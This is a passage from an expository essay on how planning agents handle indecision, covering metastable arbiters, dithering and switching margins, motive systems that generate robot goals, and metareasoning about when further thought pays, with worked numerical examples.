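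The only sure way to avoid freezing is to remove the decision, for example by always waiting for the train. Lamport considers this impractical, because no driver will wait for a train that is an hour away. But if the driver waits only when the train is less than ten minutes away, he has to decide whether it is that close, and he could freeze on that decision too.

### Metastable circuits

Computer engineers have faced this problem in practice. An arbiter is a circuit that chooses between separate options based on a continuous input, for example by deciding which of two signals arrived first. In Lamport's main example, a device attached to a computer sets a flag when it needs attention, and the processor checks the flag at every instruction. If the device sets the flag just as the processor checks it, the voltage may be 2.5 volts, halfway between 0 volts for "no" and 5 volts for "yes". One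 part of the processor may then read it as a no and another as a yes. It hardly matters whether the processor responds to the device now or one instruction later, but it has to do one or the other.

A circuit in this halfway condition is metastable. Ginosar (2011), in *Metastability and Synchronizers*, compares it to a golf ball stopped on top of a hump. The slightest disturbance will make the ball roll down one side, but nobody can predict which side or when.

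The circuit moves away from balance exponentially. If its voltage starts a small distance *V*₀ from the balance point, the distance after time *t* is *V*₀e^(*t*/τ), where τ is a constant that depends on the circuit. It has decided when this distance reaches some fixed level *V*₁, which takes

*t* = τ ln(*V*₁/*V*₀).

Starting ten times closer to balance therefore adds only about 2.3τ to the time. If *V*₀ is exactly zero, the formula gives an infinite time, but an exact zero is very unlikely. Nobody knows *V*₀ in a given case, so engineers work with probabilities. The chance that a circuit which is metastable now will still be metastable after time *t* is

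e^(−*t*/τ).

After a wait of 10τ, the chance that the circuit is still undecided is about 1 in 22,000, and each further 10τ divides it by another 22,000. Ginosar gives the example of a poor circuit running hot at a low voltage, in which one clock tick lasts 10τ. If the designer allows one tick for the decision, the circuit fails about once a minute (his formula gives nearly two minutes). With two ticks, it fails about once a month, and with three, about once in 1,000 years. In a better circuit, where one tick lasts 100τ, the average time between failures is 4 × 10²⁹ years with one tick.

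Waiting therefore works very well, provided the designer knows to allow for it. Lamport says engineers didn't recognize the problem for years because they didn't believe their circuits could produce a half. He thinks some early computers probably failed once or twice a week as a result.

Ginosar also describes a spacecraft, J, that passed a year of tests and then blew up its own power supply. Two circuits had read the same signal separately, and one settled on 1 while the other settled on 0. The resulting inconsistent logic state turned on too many units at once. A planning agent could fail in a similar way if two of its parts separately chose between two nearly equal plans. The wheels might start on one plan while the arm started on the other. It would be safer for one part to decide and pass its decision to the rest.

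### How far the argument reaches

Lamport's proof depends on continuity, which he can't test directly because no measurement is infinitely precise. He treats his principle like Kepler's law that planets move in ellipses. Measurements fit an ellipse closely, but they can't prove that an orbit is exactly one. Similarly, no experiment can show that a decision would take forever, but in practice we should expect a few decisions to take far longer than usual. Lamport notes that test equipment designed to find the point of indecision can delay an arbiter for milliseconds when it normally decides in a microsecond.

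*Why You Can't Build an Arbiter* points out that the assumption of continuity needs a proof for the device in question, since some reasonable models that mix discrete and continuous quantities permit a reliable arbiter. James Anderson and Mohamed Gouda later derived the problem for computer circuits without assuming continuity. Lamport was less sure about quantum physics, where some measurements can give only one of a few separate results. He analysed a device designed to use this to decide in a fixed time and found that it would sometimes fail to give an answer, but he had no general proof.

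The argument also applies to people if they are continuous mechanisms. Lamport mentions two psychological models of how long people take to choose between two responses. Both predict that the time rises to infinity as the evidence approaches balance. Yet researchers assumed that the time stayed finite when they drew curves through their data, and Lamport complains that they ignored this prediction.

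Most planning agents are programs on digital computers, and a program that compares two stored scores doesn't have the donkey's problem. Each stored bit has a voltage that clearly means 0 or 1, because the computer doesn't read it while it's changing. Comparing 7.2 with 7.2 takes no longer than comparing 7.2 with 3. Metastability can still arise where signals enter from outside, but a well-designed circuit makes it so rare that a robot is much more likely to break down for some other reason.

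A program can still stall on a near-tie if it must find a clear winner before acting. Suppose a robot can measure the difference in value between two routes, but each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 4. To tell the routes apart with reasonable confidence, it must average enough measurements to reduce the error to about half the true difference. If the true difference is 2, this takes 16 measurements. If it is 0.2, it takes 1,600, and if the routes are equally good, no number is enough. The physicist Edward Fredkin observed that the closer two options are in value, the harder it is to choose between them and the less the choice matters. The robot would therefore spend most of its time on the decisions that matter least. Choosing whichever route looks better after 16 measurements would avoid this, though the choice would sometimes be little better than a coin toss.

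### Dithering

Software is more likely to dither between options than to freeze like the donkey. Lamport's driver, for example, starts to cross the track, hesitates, and switches between the brake and the accelerator.

Suppose a robot is halfway between two chargers, each 10 steps away. It estimates each charger's value as minus the distance to it, plus a random error with a standard deviation of 3. After every step, it makes a fresh estimate of both values and heads for whichever charger looks better.

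If the robot's first step is to the right, the right-hand charger is 9 steps away and the left-hand one is 11, so the right-hand charger is better by 2. The robot's estimate of this difference includes two independent errors, so its standard deviation is √(3² + 3²), or about 4.24. The robot turns back if the net error towards the left-hand charger is more than 2, which is 0.47 standard deviations. The chance of this is about 0.32.

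The designer can make the robot less likely to turn back by adding a switching margin, so that it changes direction only if the other charger looks better by more than a set amount. With a margin of 6, the errors have to shift the comparison towards the left-hand charger by more than 8, or 1.89 standard deviations, which reduces the chance of turning back to about 0.03.

| Steps from the centre | Chance of turning back without a margin | Chance of turning back with a margin of 6 |
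|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.009 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.002 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.0005 |

Each step towards a charger increases its lead by 2, so a margin of 6 has the same effect as being three steps closer to it. With the margin, the robot walks straight to a charger 96% of the time, compared with about half the time without it, and the average journey falls from about 11.9 steps to 10.1.

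The dithering in this example does little harm, because the robot soon gets close enough to one charger for the errors not to matter. With much larger errors, distance would hardly affect its decisions, and it would walk almost at random. A purely random walk would take 100 steps on average to reach either charger, so a robot with enough power for 40 steps would usually run out on the way.

The robot dithers because it makes new errors at each step. If it made one set of errors at the start and kept them, it might go to the wrong charger, but it wouldn't turn back. Averaging several estimates therefore helps too. If the robot stopped after its first step and averaged four estimates of each charger, its chance of turning back would fall from 0.32 to 0.17. However, an agent that averages new estimates with old ones is slower to notice a real change.

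### What the margin costs

A switching margin has a similar drawback. Suppose that after the robot's first step to the right, a queue forms at the right-hand charger, and waiting in it is as bad as walking 7 more steps. The right-hand charger is now worth −16 and the left-hand one −11, so the robot should turn back. A robot with exact estimates and no margin would do so, but one with a margin of 6 would carry on, because turning back is better by only 5, and it would end up 5 steps worse off.

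With the random errors included, the robot's chance of turning back straight away is 0.88 without the margin and 0.41 with it. If it carries on for another step, it moves further from the better charger, so the advantage of turning back falls from 5 to 3. With the margin, its chance of turning back at the next check is then only 0.24. Overall, a robot with the margin never turns back in about 37% of cases. If it does turn back late, each extra step to the right adds two steps to its trip, one out and one back.

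The best margin therefore depends on how noisy the estimates are and how often the options really change. With exact estimates, the robot would never lose more than 6 by refusing to switch, and it would not need a margin in this example because its first step would decide between the options. A designer who gives the robot a better sensor should also reduce the margin, or the robot will ignore improvements that it can now detect reliably.

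The margin also leaves a point at which a tiny difference changes the decision, now at an advantage of 6 instead of zero, so Lamport's argument still applies there. The engineer Thomas Chaney showed in 1979 that even a Schmitt trigger, a circuit with a built-in switching margin, can become metastable. But the margin makes it much harder for the robot to go back and forth. After switching to the left-hand charger, it will switch back only if the right-hand one looks better by more than 6, so the estimated difference has to swing by more than 12.

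The robot will still switch if the values change enough. If the right-hand charger breaks down and its value falls to −1,000, the margin makes practically no difference, and the robot turns back at its next check. It responds this quickly because it still compares both chargers at every step. An agent with an intention, a stronger form of persistence, would not reconsider its choice without cause.

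## What does the designer supply to set the agent moving?

A household robot may know that there are dirty plates in the sink and that washing makes plates clean. It can infer that if it washes the plates, they will be clean and still round, and the sink will be empty. It can draw all these conclusions without washing anything, because inference rules only turn beliefs into more beliefs. A planner also needs a goal, which describes how things should be. If the designer leaves the goal empty, every state satisfies it, including the present one, so the shortest correct plan has no steps.

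Planning researchers could ignore this gap for a long time because a person typed in the goal. Coddington's *Motivations for MADbot* describes the usual arrangement, in which an outside user supplies every goal in advance and the planner finishes once it has a plan. A robot that works alone for weeks has to get its next goal from somewhere else.

An agent can't easily reason its way to a first goal. On the standard accounts described in *Software Agents with Concerns of their Own* (2015), an agent adopts a goal only if it believes the goal will help with goals it already has, so an agent with no goals never adopts any. The paper tries to do without initial goals. Its agents follow rules, come to see themselves as if they were pursuing goals, and may then adopt the goals they have discovered. But someone still has to write the rules and the method of discovery. *Where do goals come from?*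 (2014) found no general explanation in robotics, neuroscience or psychology of how an agent that starts with no goals could acquire them.

Designers therefore supply a prime mover, or built-in starting point, and an agent may need more than one kind. A standing motive gives it a continuing source of goals, but R2D1 also needed a rule for when to stop reasoning and a default action to take at that point. With only a five-minute limit, it would have stopped reasoning and had nothing to do.

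### From drive to goal to plan

Hawes (2011), in *A survey of motivation frameworks for intelligent systems*, divides the design of a motive system into three problems: encoding the system's needs, which he calls drives, generating particular goals from those drives in the current situation, and selecting which goals to act on. He works from a scenario about a futuristic household robot. Addison (2024), in *la VIDA*, borrows the robot, Alfred, and gives it the role of housekeeper, which its program links to the drive "maintain order".

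Unlike a goal such as "the kitchen is clean", a drive such as "maintain order" doesn't describe a state that Alfred could reach and be done with. To turn a drive into a goal, the program needs a measure of the drive's current strength.

In *Why does an Agent Act*, Morignot and Hayes-Roth give an office robot five motives, adapted from the psychologist Abraham Maslow's list of human needs. The motives concern its battery, its safety, requests from others, its own jobs and unexplored areas. The battery motive strengthens steeply as the charge falls, and recharging resets it. When a motive passes a threshold and no current goal would satisfy it, the program creates a goal that would.

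The program chooses its next reasoning step by scoring each one it could run. For each motive, it multiplies the motive's importance relative to the others (its weight) by the motive's current strength and by the relevance of the step's goal to that motive. It then adds up the results for each step and runs the step with the highest total.

The same formula applies to Alfred's goals. Suppose Alfred has two drives, order with a weight of 2 and energy with a weight of 3, and either drive creates a goal when its strength passes 4. After breakfast, the order drive has a strength of 6 and the energy drive has a strength of 1. Only the order drive passes 4, so Alfred's one goal is a clean kitchen. The planner breaks this goal into smaller tasks and then into actions such as collecting the plates and filling the sink.

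Halfway through the washing-up, the energy drive reaches 5 and creates a second goal, to recharge. If each goal is fully relevant to its own drive and irrelevant to the other, recharging scores 3 × 5 = 15 and cleaning scores 2 × 6 = 12. Alfred goes to its charger, the energy drive drops to zero, and Alfred returns to the sink. If the designer had given both drives a weight of 2, recharging would have scored 10, and Alfred would have kept washing until the energy drive passed 6.

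The designer chooses these weights to suit the robot's job and surroundings. Morignot and Hayes-Roth describe a "starving artist", which gives learning more weight than its physical needs, and suggest giving the battery motive more weight in a building with few electrical outlets. A robot that recognizes such a building could adjust the weights itself. In one of their scenarios, the office robot stops to recharge while delivering a book and some photocopies, then completes both deliveries. At that stage, they had shown only that the method could work and had not yet measured how well the robot did with different weights.

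Addison tests the chain with a scenario in which Alfred is separated from its family on a sea voyage and ends up on an unfamiliar shore with a full battery. None of its old goals apply, since there is no rubbish to collect and no floor to vacuum. A robot with only a list of household goals would have no reason to act, but Alfred still has its drives and values and can use them to choose new goals from a library.

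In Addison's experiments, the program achieved more useful goals on average with the motive system than without it. But Addison wrote most of the information about the goals, including how useful each one was, by hand for a small artificial world. The result supports the method of selection, but it is weak evidence of how a real robot would cope on an island. Alfred was also limited to choosing from goals that somebody had put in the library.

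### Where the chain of reasons stops

Alfred fills the sink to wash the plates, washes the plates to get the kitchen clean, and cleans the kitchen to maintain order. The program contains no reason for maintaining order. Luck and d'Inverno (1998), in *Motivated Behaviour for Goal Adoption*, build a theory of agents around motives like this one, which they call "non-derivative" because they don't come from any other goal. Their example is greed, which doesn't specify anything to achieve but can give rise to the goal of robbing a bank.

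Luck and d'Inverno need some agents to have their own motives because they define an agent as an object that serves a goal, usually someone else's. Even a table counts as an agent while it holds up your computer. If every agent took its goals from another agent, the chain would have no beginning. Autonomous agents start the chain by generating goals from their own motives.

In their formal model, a motive consists of its kind, its strength and a marker for whether the strength is fixed or can vary. The agent also has a store of known goals. It adopts the set of goals that would best serve its motives, given the goals it already has, and it drops goals on the same basis. This rule defines which goals the agent should adopt but isn't a practical way to find them. A store of only 20 goals contains 2²⁰ possible sets, or just over a million, and an agent that compared them all could stall before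 it began to plan.

Researchers disagree about whether an agent's reasons for acting should all derive from a single motive. *How Intrinsic Motivation Underlies Embodied Open-Ended Behavior* (2026), a review of theories of motivation, argues that they should. It uses a dishwashing robot to show the problem with hand-picked rewards. The engineer might reward clean dishes per hour, provided none break, and add rewards for delicate glasses, quiet and low energy use. Each item needs a weight, and the choice of weights is arbitrary. If the owner then moves the robot to a student canteen that has no delicate glasses, the engineer may want different weights, but by then it's too late to change them.

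The review gives the agent one permanent objective and treats drives and goals as temporary means to it. In one version, the agent tries to keep the widest possible variety of future actions and situations open. Roughly, it maximizes the logarithm of the number of paths it could take. A robot with two possible actions at each of the next three steps has eight paths, and log₂ 8 = 3. A robot with a flat battery has only one path, staying where it is, and log₂ 1 = 0. The robot therefore has a reason to recharge without needing a separate battery motive. This objective would always give the robot something to do, but not necessarily a useful task such as washing the dishes.

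Every chain of reasons has to stop somewhere, but different chains can stop at different motives. This refutes the review's argument that there has to be a single objective because we could otherwise ask which higher goal switches each lower one on, and so on without end. Beaudoin and Sloman (1991), in *A Proposal for a Study of Motive Processing*, hold that people have several independent sources of motivation and no top-level goal from which the rest derive.

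A single objective does provide a way to settle conflicts. Beaudoin and Sloman doubt that people have one scale on which to compare, say, looking after their health with staying on good terms with friends. They argue that such a scale would make people's preferences more consistent than they are. A designer can impose a scale on a robot, as Morignot and Hayes-Roth do with their weights, but the review's complaint that such numbers are arbitrary then applies.

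An agent with many motives also needs a way to ignore some of them, because deliberating about every possible goal would leave no time for anything else. Beaudoin and Sloman propose a filter that gives each new goal a quick, rough score for its "insistence", based on how important and urgent it seems. The agent considers the goal only if the score passes a threshold, which can rise while the agent is busy with something important.

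The filter was to be tested on a simulated nursemaid in charge of robot babies, which can fall into ditches, run out of battery or start hitting each other when their play area gets crowded. If the nursemaid is arranging to get an injured baby to the infirmary, a report of another baby at the edge of a ditch should pass the filter, but a report of a half-empty battery should not. The filter has to be crude to be quick, so it will sometimes block an important goal.

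### Goals from outside or inside the planner

Coddington uses MADbot, a robot that plans and acts on its own motives, to show what can go wrong in getting from a motive to a plan. She compares two ways of connecting them. Her example is a Mars rover with 100 units of battery charge and two initial goals from scientists, each to photograph an object.

In one version, a component outside the planner supplies the motives. It tracks the rover's battery, free storage space, distance travelled and time since its last panoramic picture, and issues a goal whenever one of these passes a threshold. The rover's first six actions take 116 units of time. The threshold for a new panorama is 100, so the component issues a goal to take one, and the planner fits it into the rest of the plan. Later the battery falls to 30, below its threshold of 40, and the component issues a goal to recharge. The component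 continues to issue goals after the rover has taken both photographs.

The planner in this version has no information about the battery, so it may schedule the recharge too late. Coddington reports that the planner often left a new goal until the end of the plan. When the recharge goal appears, the rover is 10 units of charge away from a recharge point. If the rover first completes the rest of its plan, it will spend 10 units driving to the last object and 5 photographing it. That leaves 15 units, but driving back the way it came to the nearest recharge point takes 20. Raising the threshold would make the rover less likely to run out of charge on the way, but it would have to make more frequent trips to recharge.

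In the other version, Coddington writes the limits into the planner's description of each action. The rover can't make a trip that would take its battery below 40, so a valid plan can't strand it. But the planner now has much more to work out. Of the three planners she tried, one reported that it could find no plan, one ran out of time after 30 minutes, and the third found a plan with some unnecessary actions. The two that failed quickly found plans when she included only one or two of the limits. A designer can thus bring on the Hamlet syndrome by giving the planner too many limits to satisfy.

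This version also does nothing unless someone gives it a goal. A rule against driving with a low battery constrains the rover's trips but gives it no reason to make one, and the rover can obey the rule by staying still. Coddington proposes a mixture in which the planner handles the battery and the rover's sense of position, while the separate component issues goals for taking panoramas and sending data. The division makes sense because a flat battery would end the mission, while a late panorama would do little harm.

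*Unified Mind Model* (2025), a design for agents built on language models, also has a separate component for managing goals. One module sets and adjusts the goals, and another reports progress on the current task. The designers chose this as a simple substitute for human motivation, which they considered too complex to reproduce.

### Reflexes for unplanned situations

Even with a clear goal, an agent may have to act before it has a plan for its situation. In *Deliberation Scheduling for Time-Critical Sequential Decision Making*, Dean, Kaelbling and colleagues (1993) designed a robot that always has something to do, however little it has planned.

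Their robot moves through a building, and in the experiments its attempts to turn or go forward worked 80% of the time. A fixed list of actions would soon go wrong, so the robot uses a policy, which gives an action for every state it could be in. A state is a location and the direction the robot is facing, so a building with 1,422 locations and four directions has 5,688 states. The time for each round of improving a policy can grow with the cube of the number of states, so a round covering all 5,688 could take about 184,000 times as long as a round covering 100.

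The planner therefore works on a small set of states, called the envelope. It starts by finding one path to the goal and putting the states along it in the envelope. It then works out the best action for each of these states. For every state outside the envelope, the robot has reflexes, simple default actions the designer chose in advance. Together, the planned actions and the reflexes give the robot an instruction for every state in the building.

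A second process improves the policy while the robot is moving. It can add the states the robot is most likely to stray into, or remove states the robot has already passed and probably won't revisit. Every so often it sends the robot a new policy and receives the robot's current position. If the robot has strayed outside the envelope, it follows its reflexes until they bring it back or a better policy arrives.

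Dean and colleagues tested this in simulation on 25 pairs of starting points and goals. The robot took 71 steps on average to reach the goal. A robot whose planner always worked on the whole building took 87 steps when the planner sent out its policy after each round of improvement. It took 246 when the planner sent nothing until it had found the best policy, presumably because the robot spent much of that time without a useful policy.

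So most of the gain came from acting on an unfinished policy. Restricting the planning to an envelope saved only another 16 steps. That difference was statistically significant, although the program still had bugs. The envelope should matter more in larger buildings, where Dean and colleagues considered planning for every state infeasible.

### Doing nothing is also a default

The simplest reflex is to stay put. It seems cautious, and designers may choose it without thinking of it as a choice. In the scoring system that Dean and colleagues use, however, it can be the worst thing to do. The robot scores −1 for each step it spends away from its goal and 0 once it gets there. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less. A robot that leaves the envelope and then stays where it is for ever scores

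−1 − γ − γ² − … = −1/(1 − γ).

No policy can score lower than this. If γ is 0.99, the total is −100, compared with about −18 for a robot that reaches its goal in 20 steps.

The choice of reflex also affects how the robot plans. Suppose it must choose between a 20-step route with a 5% chance of straying outside the envelope at the start and a safe 24-step route. If the robot would stand still forever after straying, the short route has an expected score of about −22.3 and the safe one scores −21.4, so it should take the safe route. If it would soon recover and reach the goal in 30 steps total, the short route's expected score rises to −18.6, so it should take the short route.

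Dean and colleagues found the first calculation far too pessimistic for their robot, since the planner would usually supply a new policy that got it moving again. They changed the planner's model so that a robot outside the envelope always had some chance of getting back in. The right probability depended on how the robot would plan later, which in turn depended on the probability. They looked for a value that worked reasonably well in practice instead of solving for it exactly, and found one without much difficulty.

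Whether staying put is safe depends on the surroundings. MADbot has a safety motive for when an action fails, and the safe response may be to stay where it is and report its position. That suits a rover on firm ground with no traffic. Lamport's driver can also stop safely in front of a tree, but not on a railway line. A household robot that freezes on the stairs may trip someone, and one that freezes with the tap running will flood the kitchen. The designer might do better to give Alfred a short sequence of actions, such as turning off the tap, putting down anything it is holding and moving to the side of the room. Alfred would have to do this without further planning.

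### Whose goal is it?

A sceptic may object that a supplied motive is never the robot's own. Alfred tidies the kitchen because its makers wanted tidy kitchens, so the goal is theirs and Alfred is only their tool. On this view, which *Machine Intentions* (Berkich, 2018) discusses, a machine's agency is at most derived from its designer's, even if its behaviour sometimes surprises the designer.

The philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker defended a strong version in 1981. She argued that an agent must be able to form intentions, which involves thinking "I shall do this". A machine can't have this thought, in her view, because rule-governed processing can't produce a first-person point of view. Berkich replies that people often act intentionally without any such thought. A caveman who had to think it before climbing a tree to escape a sabre-toothed tiger would lose valuable time. Berkich prefers the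 philosopher Donald Davidson's account, on which someone acts intentionally if they favour some result, believe that the action will bring it about, and act because of that attitude and belief, in the right way. Berkich grants that further argument is needed to show that a machine can have beliefs and attitudes at all.

Berkich also denies that a machine contains only what its programmer put into it. Robots gather information through sensors and learn by trial and error, and some programs evolve by mutation and selection. The Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity mapped the ground and chose their own routes. These examples show that a machine's plans can be its own. They are less convincing about motives, because mission control chose the rovers' destinations, and whoever evolves a program decides what counts as success.

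A better reply is that people didn't choose their motives from nothing either. Biology gave them hunger and curiosity, and upbringing gave them many of their other concerns. Someone who later decides to care about something new bases that decision on what they already care about. If a motive had to originate with an agent to be the agent's own, people's motives wouldn't be their own either.

The sceptic can answer that evolution had no purpose in mind, whereas Alfred's makers did. The difference is real, but it isn't clear why it should matter. Parents may deliberately raise a child to be tidy, and the child can still come to value tidiness for its own sake. Baker herself later argued that being made for a purpose does not make a thing deficient, though she still thought that only persons have a full first-person point of view.

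What the agent does with the motive may matter more. *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes systems that are merely driven by the goals they were given from agents that develop new goals while pursuing them. The new goals depend on the agent's experience, so two robots of the same model could end up with different ones. By this standard, Alfred could start with its makers' goals and still acquire some of its own.

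The objection doesn't affect whether Alfred starts moving, since the drive creates a goal when it reaches its threshold, whoever the drive belongs to. But goals that are more fully the robot's own are harder for its makers to predict. Rolf and Crook, who work on robots that create new goals, ask how designers can ensure that such goals lead to ethical behaviour, and suggest basing them on social values. When a robot can choose only from a fixed library of goals, its designer can at least read the list beforehand.

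## How can an agent tell that further thought no longer pays?

A fixed time limit gives every decision the same amount of thought. A robot with a five-minute limit thinks for the full five minutes even if it notices the bomb on the wagon after ten seconds, and it stops then even if one more inference would have revealed the bomb. To use its time better, the agent needs to estimate, as it thinks, how much its choice would improve with more thought.

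### Anytime algorithms

An agent that stops planning early needs something to act on. Many planners produce nothing until they finish, so interrupting one just before it finishes wastes all its work. Dean and Boddy (1988), in *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning*, proposed using "anytime algorithms", which give an answer whenever they are interrupted and predictably give better answers the longer they run. For example, a route planner could start with any route that reaches the destination and then look for shortcuts until the robot has to leave.

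In Dean and Boddy's example, a robot has to identify objects on a conveyor belt before they reach the end. A partition hides part of the belt, and someone behind it puts objects on at irregular intervals. If several objects arrive close together, the robot has little time for each. A program that always needs four seconds is useless when there are only three, and it can't take advantage of ten. An anytime algorithm would give the robot a rough answer in three seconds and a better one in ten.

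The agent can decide when to stop by using the algorithm's performance profile, which records the average quality of its answers after each amount of running time. Suppose the agent earns 10 points for a correct identification and loses 1 point for each second of thought, because thinking holds up the belt.

| Seconds of thought | Chance of a correct answer | Expected points before time cost | Expected points after time cost |
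|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 70% | 7.0 | 6.0 |
| 2 | 82% | 8.2 | 6.2 |
| 3 | 89% | 8.9 | 5.9 |
| 4 | 93% | 9.3 | 5.3 |

The robot should stop after two seconds, because a third would gain it 0.7 points and lose it 1. If it lost only 0.5 points per second, it should stop after three.

Here each second of thought helps less than the one before, so the robot can stop as soon as the next second would gain fewer points than it loses. That rule would fail with a program that produced nothing for four seconds and then always gave the right answer. The first second would gain nothing, so the robot would guess immediately, for an expected score of 5 points, although waiting for the answer would score 10 − 4 = 6.

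With several objects on the belt, the robot also has to divide its time between them. Dean and Boddy show that if each second spent on an object helps less than the last, the robot can cut the time into short slices and give each slice to the object whose answer would improve most. Suppose two objects are both four seconds from the end of the belt. Successive seconds on the first add 2.0, 1.2, 0.7 and 0.4 points, as in the table. The second is easier to identify, and successive seconds on it add 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. The robot should spend three seconds on the first and one on the second, which gains 4.7 points, compared with 4.4 for two seconds on each.

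This scheduling also takes time, but Dean and Boddy treat that time as negligible when there are only a few objects, so their model avoids the regress of deciding how to decide. *Solving Time-Dependent Planning Problems* (Boddy and Dean, 1989) later applied the approach to a mobile robot that has to plan its own paths.

A robot may also need to run one anytime algorithm on the results of another. *Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent Systems* (Zilberstein, 1996) surveys the problems of controlling such combinations. For example, suppose a robot has four seconds to recognize its surroundings and plan a route, and it succeeds only if it gets both right. Recognition is 70%, 90% and 95% reliable after one, two and three seconds, and planning is 60%, 80% and 85% reliable. The robot should spend two seconds on each, which gives it a 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% chance of success. Spending three seconds on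 one and one second on the other would reduce this to 60% or less.

Some algorithms do better with more time but have to know their time limit before they start. A designer can turn one of these into an anytime algorithm by running it with limits of 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds, and so on, and keeping the latest finished answer. The worst time for an interruption is just before a run ends. If that is the 8-second run, almost 15 seconds have passed, and the agent has to use the answer from the 4-second run. After the first second, the agent always has an answer from a run at least a quarter as long as the total time so far.

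### The value of a computation

A performance profile is an average over past problems, so it leaves out what the agent has learned about the present one. After one second, the robot at the conveyor belt may have a perfectly clear view of a bottle, but according to the table it should think for another second. Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, instead evaluate each step of reasoning separately, as if it were an action in the world. The value of a computation is

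*E*[value of the best-looking action afterwards] − value of the best-looking action now − cost of the time,

where *E* means the average over the possible results of the computation. The agent runs the computation with the highest value, updates its estimates and repeats. When no computation has a positive value, it acts.

Suppose action A is worth 10, and action B is equally likely to be worth 15 or 3. B is worth 9 on average, so an agent that has to act now should take A. But suppose the agent can first compute what B is worth, and doing so reduces its payoff by 0.5. It then takes B if B is worth 15 and A if B is worth 3, which gives it (15 + 10)/2 = 12.5 on average, or 12 after the reduction. The value of the computation is therefore 12 − 10 = 2, so the agent should run it. The computation would be worth running as long as it reduced the payoff by less than 2.5.

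If B were worth either 9 or 3, the computation would not be worth running, however little time it took, because the agent would choose A whatever the result. R1D1's proof about the wagon's wheels likewise had no value, because the robot would have pulled the wagon out however many times the wheels were going to turn.

The value of a computation depends on how much it might change the agent's estimate, which is not the same as how uncertain the agent is. In *Rational partial state-graph search*, a survey of this research, Frank considers this one of Russell and Wefald's fundamental insights. A robot may have no idea whether it will rain tomorrow, but if it has already made full use of its weather data, thinking longer won't change its forecast.

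Alexander, Raja and colleagues point out in *Design Paradigms for Meta-Control in Multiagent Systems* that events may also take a different course, so that an agent never faces the decision it is thinking about. Suppose a minute's thought about how to cross a courtyard would improve the robot's route by 4 points, but there is only a 10% chance that the robot will have to cross it. The thought is then worth 0.4 points on average, so the robot should postpone it if using that minute would lose it more than 0.4 points.

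### The limits of looking one step ahead

To calculate the value of a computation, the agent has to predict what it will do afterwards. Russell and Wefald assume the agent will act immediately, as if each computation were the last. This makes the calculation much easier, but they show the assumption is "untenable in general".

For example, suppose A is worth 10 and the agent estimates that B is worth 6. The agent can run two computations. Each reduces its utility by 0.1 and is equally likely to raise or lower its estimate for B by 3. After either computation alone, the estimate will be 9 or 3. Both are below 10, so neither computation alone can change the agent's choice, and each has a value of −0.1. An agent that looks only one computation ahead therefore takes A at once.

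The agent would do better to run the first computation, then run the second only if the first raises its estimate of B to 9. Half the time, the first result is unfavourable and the agent takes A. Otherwise, the second computation either lowers the estimate back to 6 or raises it to 12. If the estimate reaches 12, the agent takes B and gains 2. This happens a quarter of the time, so the average gain is 0.5. The agent always runs the first computation and half the time also runs the second, which reduces the average gain by 0.15, leaving a net gain of 0.35.

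Looking two steps ahead solves this problem but fails when the agent needs three favourable results. Suppose the estimate for B starts at 3 and there are three computations. Any two of them can raise it to 9 at most. Three favourable results would raise it to 12, which happens one time in eight, for an average gain of 0.25. An agent that stops at the first unfavourable result loses only 0.1 + 0.05 + 0.025 = 0.175 on average by computing, so it should start. The designer can't keep extending how far the agent looks ahead, because the work grows too quickly. With 20 possible computations and two possible results for each, there are 40 cases to consider one step ahead and 64,000 three steps ahead.

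In *Selecting Computations*, Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012) prove that if an agent decides whether to keep thinking by looking only one step ahead, it may stop too early but never too late. Whenever it would run another computation under this rule, it would also do so under the best possible policy. The rule is therefore unlikely to cause the Hamlet syndrome, provided that the agent's estimates are right.

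An obvious improvement is to let the agent consider several computations as a package. In the first example, running both computations regardless of the results would bring a net gain of 0.3 (0.5 minus 0.2 for the computations), so the agent would find that it was worth starting. Hay and colleagues go further with a "blinkered" policy, which lets the agent consider any number of further computations about a single action, with the option to stop after each one. Since both computations in the example concern B, a blinkered agent would find the full gain of 0.35.

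They tested this policy in simulation on choices between 25 actions with unknown chances of success. They ran 1,000 trials at each of a wide range of penalties per computation, and the policy did clearly better than the other methods they tried. The one-step agent quickly reached a point where no single computation could change its choice, so lowering the penalty helped it little.

A blinkered agent can still stop too early when it needs to think about two actions together. Suppose it estimates A at 10 and B at 8, and one computation on either action is equally likely to raise or lower that action's estimate by 1.5. A can fall only to 8.5 and B can rise only to 9.5, so neither computation alone can change the choice. But if A falls and B rises, B is better by 1. If each computation takes 0.1 off the agent's result, checking A first, and then B only if A falls, yields a net gain of 0.1 on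 average.

The agent also can't give each action a fixed score for how much it deserves investigation. In an example from Hay and colleagues, one action is worth 1.5 or −1.5, another is worth 1.75 or 0.25, and finding out the value of either subtracts 0.2 from the agent's payoff. The agent can instead take a fallback whose value it knows. If the fallback is worth 0, the agent should investigate the first action first. If the fallback is worth 1, it should start with the second. Neither action has changed, but the better fallback makes it more useful to find out whether the second is worth 1.75.

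### Experiments with Othello

Board games are a convenient test because researchers can count the positions a program examines and play it against a program that searches differently. Russell and Wefald's Othello program, MGSS\*, used the one-step assumption. Its opponent used alpha-beta search, a standard method that looks a fixed number of moves ahead and skips lines that can't affect the result. Both programs judged positions in the same way. Russell and Wefald report that MGSS\* soundly beat the alpha-beta program and examined significantly fewer positions.

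In *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control*, Russell (1990) gives figures for an improved version, MGSS2. The older program had to generate every reply to a move at once, but MGSS2 could generate one and then decide whether to look at another. For a move that wasn't currently the best, it estimated the gain from a computation as

∫ *p*(*x*)(*x* − α) d*x*,

taken over all values of *x* above α. Here α is the value of the current best move, and *p*(*x*) is the probability density that the computation will change the estimate for the other move to *x*. In the earlier example with A and B, this is simply a 50% chance of 15 − 10, or 2.5.

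MGSS2 could also rule out some computations without running them. Suppose its best move is worth 10, and the opponent has a reply that reduces the value of another move to 7. The opponent will choose whichever reply is worst for the program, so other replies can't raise that move's value above 7, and MGSS2 doesn't generate them. The rules of Othello let it dismiss a whole group of replies at once, but R2D1 had no such rules for its implications.

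Russell played MGSS2 against alpha-beta search from randomly generated starting positions, alternating which program played black. He adjusted MGSS2's penalty for using time until it played at least as well as its opponent.

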